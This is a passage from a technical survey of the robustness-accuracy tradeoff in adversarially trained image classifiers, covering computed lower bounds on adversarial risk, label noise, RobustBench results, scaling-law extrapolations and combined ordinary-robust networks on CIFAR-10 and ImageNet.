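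Groups of three or more examples hardly affect the results at moderate budgets. For ten-class CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million hyperedges of size three and 10 million of size four, but adding them left the lower bound unchanged. Their upper and lower bounds stay close until the upper bound rises sharply, at about ε = 3.0 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Because the upper bound comes from a deterministic classifier, a randomised one can do little better on these datasets at smaller budgets.

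*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* reports similar results for both norms, using 100 images from each of the ten classes. Merging up to two or up to three examples gave nearly the same bound whenever the adversarial risk was below 30%. The full problem could also be solved on smaller sets, with 50 images from each of four classes. Bounds from pairs alone matched the exact solution in almost all cases up to a risk of about 30%, and differed more at higher risks, especially under ℓ∞. This is consistent with the fact that ℓ∞ balls are cubes, so any three examples in mutual conflict can be merged at one point.

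### From the sample to the population

A lowest risk near zero on a sample is only weak evidence of a low risk on new images from the same source. The best classifier for a sample does at least as well on it as the population's best classifier, whose error on a random sample averages R_ε*. The value computed from a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than the population's R_ε*. It also tends to grow with sample size, because more images leave fewer gaps between the classes. In the table, using all the training images instead of 1,000 per class more than doubles the value at ε = 2 but raises it by only about an eighth at ε = 3.5.

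A sample can hide a tradeoff that exists in the population. In the earlier example of the distribution from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, with 10,000 weak coordinates and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, two points from different classes conflict only if they differ by at most 0.12 in every coordinate. The noise makes this so unlikely that no dataset of realistic size would contain a conflict. The lowest risk computed on the sample would therefore be zero, with no tradeoff, although the tradeoff in the population is severe.

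A clearly positive value is much more informative. Replacing one of n examples changes the lowest risk on the sample by at most 1/n, so a standard concentration inequality applies. If the examples are independent draws, then with 95% confidence

R_ε* ≥ (value on the sample) − √(ln 20/(2n)).

The MNIST training set has nearly 19,000 images of the digits 1, 4 and 7, which makes the correction about 0.9 percentage points. At ε = 3, every classifier for these digits therefore has an adversarial risk of at least about 10% on the population. At ε = 2, the correction is larger than the computed value, so the sample provides no useful bound.

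The computation can thus show that robustness is limited at large budgets, but showing that robustness is possible at small budgets requires a particular classifier that performs well on new images. The best possible error of zero for CIFAR-10 does mean that if a network fails to fit the training images robustly at a usual budget, conflicts between those images are not the reason.

### Repeated and mislabelled images

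If the same image appears twice with different labels, the two copies conflict at every budget, including zero. One such pair among 50,000 images reduces the smallest distance between classes to zero, so any theorem that requires separated classes no longer applies. But the pair raises the lowest possible risk by at most 0.002 percentage points. The linear programme therefore summarises a dataset better than the smallest distance does, since a single faulty label can determine that distance.

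Copies with the same label do not conflict, but a set of 50,000 images with many repeats covers less of the population than 50,000 independent draws, so the confidence calculation above would overstate how much we know.

Relabelling a fraction δ of the examples changes the lowest possible risk on the sample by at most δ, even if each mislabelled image is close to many correctly labelled ones. At the usual values of ε, a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image will often have no neighbour within 2ε, so it causes no conflict, and the best classifier for the sample gives the wrong label to the whole ball around it.

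On the population, by contrast, random labelling mistakes keep both risks above zero. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, every classifier has a standard risk of about 1% or more, measured against the recorded labels. This minimum cannot be detected from a sample in which no image appears twice, because the lowest standard risk on such a sample is always zero. A classifier that fits the wrong labels may also mislabel new images similar to the mislabelled ones, so a small loss of accuracy on the training set does not necessarily mean lower accuracy on new data.

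## Accuracy and robustness measured in trained networks

A classifier exists that makes no errors on the CIFAR-10 training images, even when an adversary perturbs them within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Trained networks do much worse on new images, where the best has an adversarial risk of about 26%. Possible reasons include too little data, the design and training of the networks, incorrect labels, and attacks that change what an image shows.

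### The best networks and their boundary mass

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack, which estimates 1 − R_ε. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that led the CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives figures for one of the most robust networks, a Swin-L with MeanSparse. MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal signals.

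| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0% to 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.8% to 100% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7% to 37.9% |

The best ordinary networks have a clean accuracy of 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, according to Bunzel.

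The last column follows from R_ε − R ≤ D_ε ≤ R_ε. The top CIFAR-10 network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 test images without an attack. The attacks change another 1,997 from right to wrong, and 7,371 stay right. The 1,997 images lie outside every ε-core, because a shift within the budget changes their predicted label. Each of the 632 may lie inside or outside a core, so the boundary mass is between 19.97% and 26.29%. Also attacking the 632 images and counting how many predictions change could narrow this range.

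The standard and adversarial risks of this network add up to 32.6%. Bahmani's lower bound on this sum is the boundary mass, which is at least 6.3 percentage points lower.

#### Errors that attacks miss

Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper estimate, because another attack might succeed where these four fail. A version of the top CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the MeanSparse step lowered this to 73.10%. A stronger evaluation of a network based on differential equations lowered its robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. The ImageNet figure in the table comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may also be too high.

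Attacks can miss errors, so the upper end of the range for boundary mass could be higher than the table shows. The lower end still holds, apart from sampling error, because every successful attack proves that an image lies outside the cores.

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by counting the correct predictions that are proven not to change under any shift within the budget. RobustBench includes one network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy on the test images is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

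### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points. The "same architecture" column includes only networks for which Bunzel found a published result for that exact architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind the same architecture | Ten most robust, behind the best |
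|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary networks depends heavily on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The top robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary network but only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network listed on RobustBench. Comparing identical architectures removes one source of difference, but the training data and methods can still differ. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes rather than later, better ones, which probably makes the gap look smaller.

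These gaps, which Bunzel describes as the robustness-accuracy tradeoff, support only claim (c) from the first section, that networks trained for robustness have higher clean error. Later networks have repeatedly improved on both clean and robust accuracy, which would be impossible if the choice between them were forced. RobustBench lists 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The current top network has about half the clean error and adversarial risk of that one.

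Among networks of the same period, higher robust accuracy often came with lower clean accuracy. The 2019 TRADES network of Zhang, Xing and colleagues has 9.0 points more robust accuracy than the 2018 network and 2.2 points less clean accuracy. The later results show that neither network was close to the best possible combination of the two.

### Too little data

Comparing two WideResNet-70-16 networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a fairly direct test of whether data is scarce. The one trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set has a clean accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%. The other, trained with additional images as well, reaches 91.10% and 65.87%. The extra data removed over a third of the clean error and a fifth of the adversarial risk.

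Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase example would lead us to expect this, since adversarial training there needs more examples to fit the correct function. It also fits the observation in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) that networks can reach almost zero error on their training images even under attack, but that this robustness carries over poorly to new images. Fitting the training set is therefore not the main obstacle for such networks.

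Later networks are trained with synthetic images from generators that learned from existing photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites the use of 50 million extra images as one way researchers kept setting robustness records on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with that many extra images has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy, although its training also differed in other ways.

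#### Extrapolating to unlimited data

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this progress could continue. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance from real images that is zero for a perfect generator. FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.54 across the settings.

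They then fitted a formula to the networks' loss on attacked test images. Let N be the number of parameters, M the number of training images and Q the FID. In simplified notation, the formula is

L = A/N^a + B(1 + Q)^t/M^b + E(1 + Q)^s,

where the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as networks grow, and the second as the training set grows. The third does not depend on either, so it sets a floor that only better images can lower. With perfect images, the floor is E.

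Bartoldson and colleagues convert losses to accuracies and predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They also put human performance at about 90%, and reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is several hundred million times the number their best network used, which was a little over 10²¹.

The estimate makes scaling alone look impractical, but it is not a lower bound on R_ε*. The floor describes one family of networks trained with one method, and another method could have a different floor. The loss in the formula also combines clean and attacked performance with a fixed weight, as TRADES does, so the fit does not isolate adversarial risk. Finally, the prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments used to fit the curve.

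### Architecture and training

Networks with the same architecture can differ in both clean and robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for 17 ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Two are Swin-B networks with 87.8 million parameters each. The one from 2022 has a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a robust accuracy of 38.8% under AutoAttack. The one from 2024 has a clean accuracy of 79.1% and a robust accuracy of 53.1%.

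The difference in robust accuracy is much too large to be chance, but the difference in clean accuracy is less certain with only 1,000 images. Since the architecture is the same, the earlier network's poor robustness must come largely from its training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) also found that small changes to the training scheme and to the first stage of the network, which turns the image into features, significantly affected robustness.

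In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) attribute the tradeoff to continuity. Most networks' scores change continuously with the input, and the researchers argue that a continuous function may be unable to represent the best decision boundary. Their main theorem concerns boundaries that simple functions can describe locally but that no single continuous function can describe everywhere, which can happen when the input space has holes.

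Continuity alone cannot explain why networks fall short of the optimum on CIFAR-10. The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues has continuous scores, based on the distance to each class, yet makes no errors on well-separated classes. Barati and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers exist around the training images but doubt that local solutions can always be joined into a global one. The nearest-class classifier doesn't require this step because the distance to each class is defined everywhere, although it may predict badly on new images.

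Barati and colleagues propose an experiment that uses a detector to separate ordinary images from attacked ones and trains a different network on each group. They report that the tradeoff vanishes on some real datasets with two networks. However, they keep only the examples that the detector sorts correctly, which may make the task easier. Two networks also have more capacity than one, so a gain would not by itself show that continuity caused the tradeoff.

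### Label noise

The best ordinary network has a clean error of only 0.5% on CIFAR-10, so the Bayes risk must be low. Unpredictable labels can therefore account directly for only about 0.5 percentage points of the top robust network's 26.3% adversarial risk. The true limit on their contribution may be slightly higher, because researchers have compared many networks on the same test images and the best score is partly luck.

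By the same argument, noisy or ambiguous labels could explain more of the adversarial risk on ImageNet. The best clean error there is 9%, so such labels could explain up to about nine points of the 37.9% adversarial risk in the first table, though some of the nine points are presumably mistakes that a better network would avoid.

Wrong labels in the training set can cause further harm that this argument does not bound, because a network that fits them robustly may also mislabel similar test images. Having more correctly labelled images nearby should reduce this effect, so label noise and scarce data may make each other's effects worse.

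### Attacks that change what the image shows

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to label images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people label about 90% of attacked images correctly, and that the remaining 10% no longer fit their original labels. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse.

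Such images account for at most about 10 of the network's 26 points of adversarial risk. Most of its errors are therefore on images that people can still recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels, a requirement close to the alternative definition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*.

The human figure of 90% is not directly comparable to a network's robust accuracy, because the images were designed to fool the network rather than the people in the study. An adversary who could search for the worst image for each person might fool people more often, so 90% is an upper estimate of human robust accuracy. The choice of network also affects how well such images fool people. In earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues cite, images designed to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look, while images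 designed to fool robust networks could mislead people even with extra time.

The 90% figure also does not set a limit that applies to every classifier, because only conflicts between images of different classes raise R_ε*. Such conflicts may exist in the wider population of photographs, but human disagreement about a single altered image does not show that they do.

### A ceiling from class overlap

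Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate an upper bound on certified robust accuracy from the overlap between classes. Random shifts within the perturbation budget blur the data and increase this overlap, and no classifier can have an adversarial risk below the Bayes risk of the blurred data.

For CIFAR-10, their ceiling is 67.49%, while the best certified network they cite, from 2023, reaches 62.84% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The small gap suggests that certified training has little room left to improve.

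RobustBench's top network casts doubt on this reading. Its measured robust accuracy is 73.71% at 8/255, and robust accuracy cannot fall when the perturbation budget shrinks. Unless the attacks missed errors on more than 6% of the test images, this network exceeds the ceiling at 2/255. Current tools may still be unable to certify that accuracy, but class overlap would not be the reason.

The weak point is the estimate of overlap, which requires the density of each class at every input. CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are too far apart to overlap when blurred by 2/255. Any positive estimate of overlap based on these images must therefore come from an assumption about the space between them.

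Such an assumption can greatly change the estimated Bayes risk. Suppose two equally likely images from different classes are at an ℓ2 distance of 8, close to the average distance from a CIFAR-10 deer to the nearest image of another class. Each class's density is estimated with a Gaussian centered on its image, with the same standard deviation in every direction. For these two images, the estimated Bayes risk is 0.003% if the standard deviation is 1, 2.3% if it is 2, and 15.9% if it is 4.

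One can test such an estimate on unmodified images. If the estimated densities imply a Bayes risk well above 0.5% for CIFAR-10 without any blurring, they are inconsistent with the error rate of the best ordinary network.

### The number of classes

The Gaussian bounds in an earlier section require more boundary mass as the number of equally common classes grows. In 2020, Qian and colleagues tested whether trained networks also become less robust when they learn more labels.

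They keep the final task the same for every network. They choose one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, and train nine networks on the same images. One learns only to tell dogs from everything else, another learns all ten labels, and the rest learn an intermediate number, with the remaining classes merged. An attack counts as successful only if it makes a network mistake a dog for something else or something else for a dog, so the ten-class network is not penalized for confusing cats with trucks.

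Averaged over 20 random orderings of the classes, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels increased. Reducing the labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing them to four or two raised robust accuracy considerably. With ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy on the same task rose slightly as the number of labels increased.

These differences must come from training. Merging the non-dog labels of a ten-class classifier turns it into a dog detector, and any dog detector can be made this way. The lowest possible error on the final task is therefore the same for all nine networks.

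Qian and colleagues also built a ten-class classifier from ten adversarially trained networks, each of which recognises one class, and predicted the class with the highest score. They compared it with a single network using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves an image in the direction that increases the loss. For the ResNet-18 architecture, the results were:

| Budget | Clean accuracy, single network | Clean accuracy, ten networks | Robust accuracy, single network | Robust accuracy, ten networks |
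|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 44.4% |

Under ℓ∞, ten networks did better on both measures, but they also have ten times as many parameters. Qian and colleagues explain the gain by showing that the directions that most increase the loss differ between the ten networks, which makes it harder for an attack to find an effective shift. The attack could also miss more errors for the same reason. They designed several attacks on the combined classifier to address this, but all used similar search methods.

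RobustBench offers a newer but less controlled comparison. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images has a clean accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same architecture has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66% with the same number of synthetic images and the same budget.

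From these figures, the boundary mass is between 22.6% and 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 32.6% and 57.3% on CIFAR-100. The ranges do not overlap, so the CIFAR-100 network has more of its inputs near decision boundaries, unless the attacks missed errors on more than 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. However, CIFAR-100 also has different photographs and only a tenth as many real training images per class, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes.

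Dai and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with the computed optimum and found a much larger gap with many classes than earlier work had found with two. Because the optimum already accounts for conflicts between classes, this is further evidence that training performs worse with many classes than the data make unavoidable.

### Combining an ordinary and a robust network

Combining an ordinary network with one that is more robust but less accurate might keep most of each network's advantage. The simplest combination averages the probabilities the two networks give each label, with weight w on the robust network and 1 − w on the ordinary one.

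Even an adversary that completely controls the ordinary network cannot change the combined prediction if the robust network's leading label stays ahead by more than (1 − w)/w, which is about 67 percentage points when w = 0.6. If the lead is smaller, the ordinary network's output can change the prediction. The combination therefore works well if the robust network is confident when it is right under attack and unsure when it is wrong on unmodified images.

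RobustBench includes two classifiers of this kind for CIFAR-10. Adaptive smoothing uses a third network to adjust the mix for each input. MixedNUTS transforms the networks' outputs before mixing them and needs no additional training. Both include a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, so the table compares them with a single robust network that has the same architecture and was trained with the same number of synthetic images.

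| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sum of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single robust network | 93.25% | 70.69% | 36.1% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 36.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 35.1% |
| Top robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 32.6% |

MixedNUTS, the combined classifier, has 1.9 points more clean accuracy than the single robust network and 1.0 point less robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of the ordinary network on RobustBench, which has no robust accuracy. If the attacks on MixedNUTS found nearly all its errors, then most of the robust network's loss of clean accuracy could have been avoided by giving up a little robustness.

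Choosing at random between two networks would do far worse than MixedNUTS. Suppose a random 69% of inputs went to the single robust network and the rest to an ordinary network with 99.5% clean accuracy and no robustness. The clean accuracy would be about 95.2%, as with MixedNUTS, but the robust accuracy would be only about 49%. Random mixing is close to the best possible on the constructed distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS beats it by about 21 points of robust accuracy, so any tradeoff there is much milder over this range of accuracy.

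Neither combined classifier matches the top network's robustness, and both are more than four points behind the best clean accuracy. Both use an older robust network, so better components might close part of this gap. The results do not rule out a tradeoff in the last few points of accuracy.
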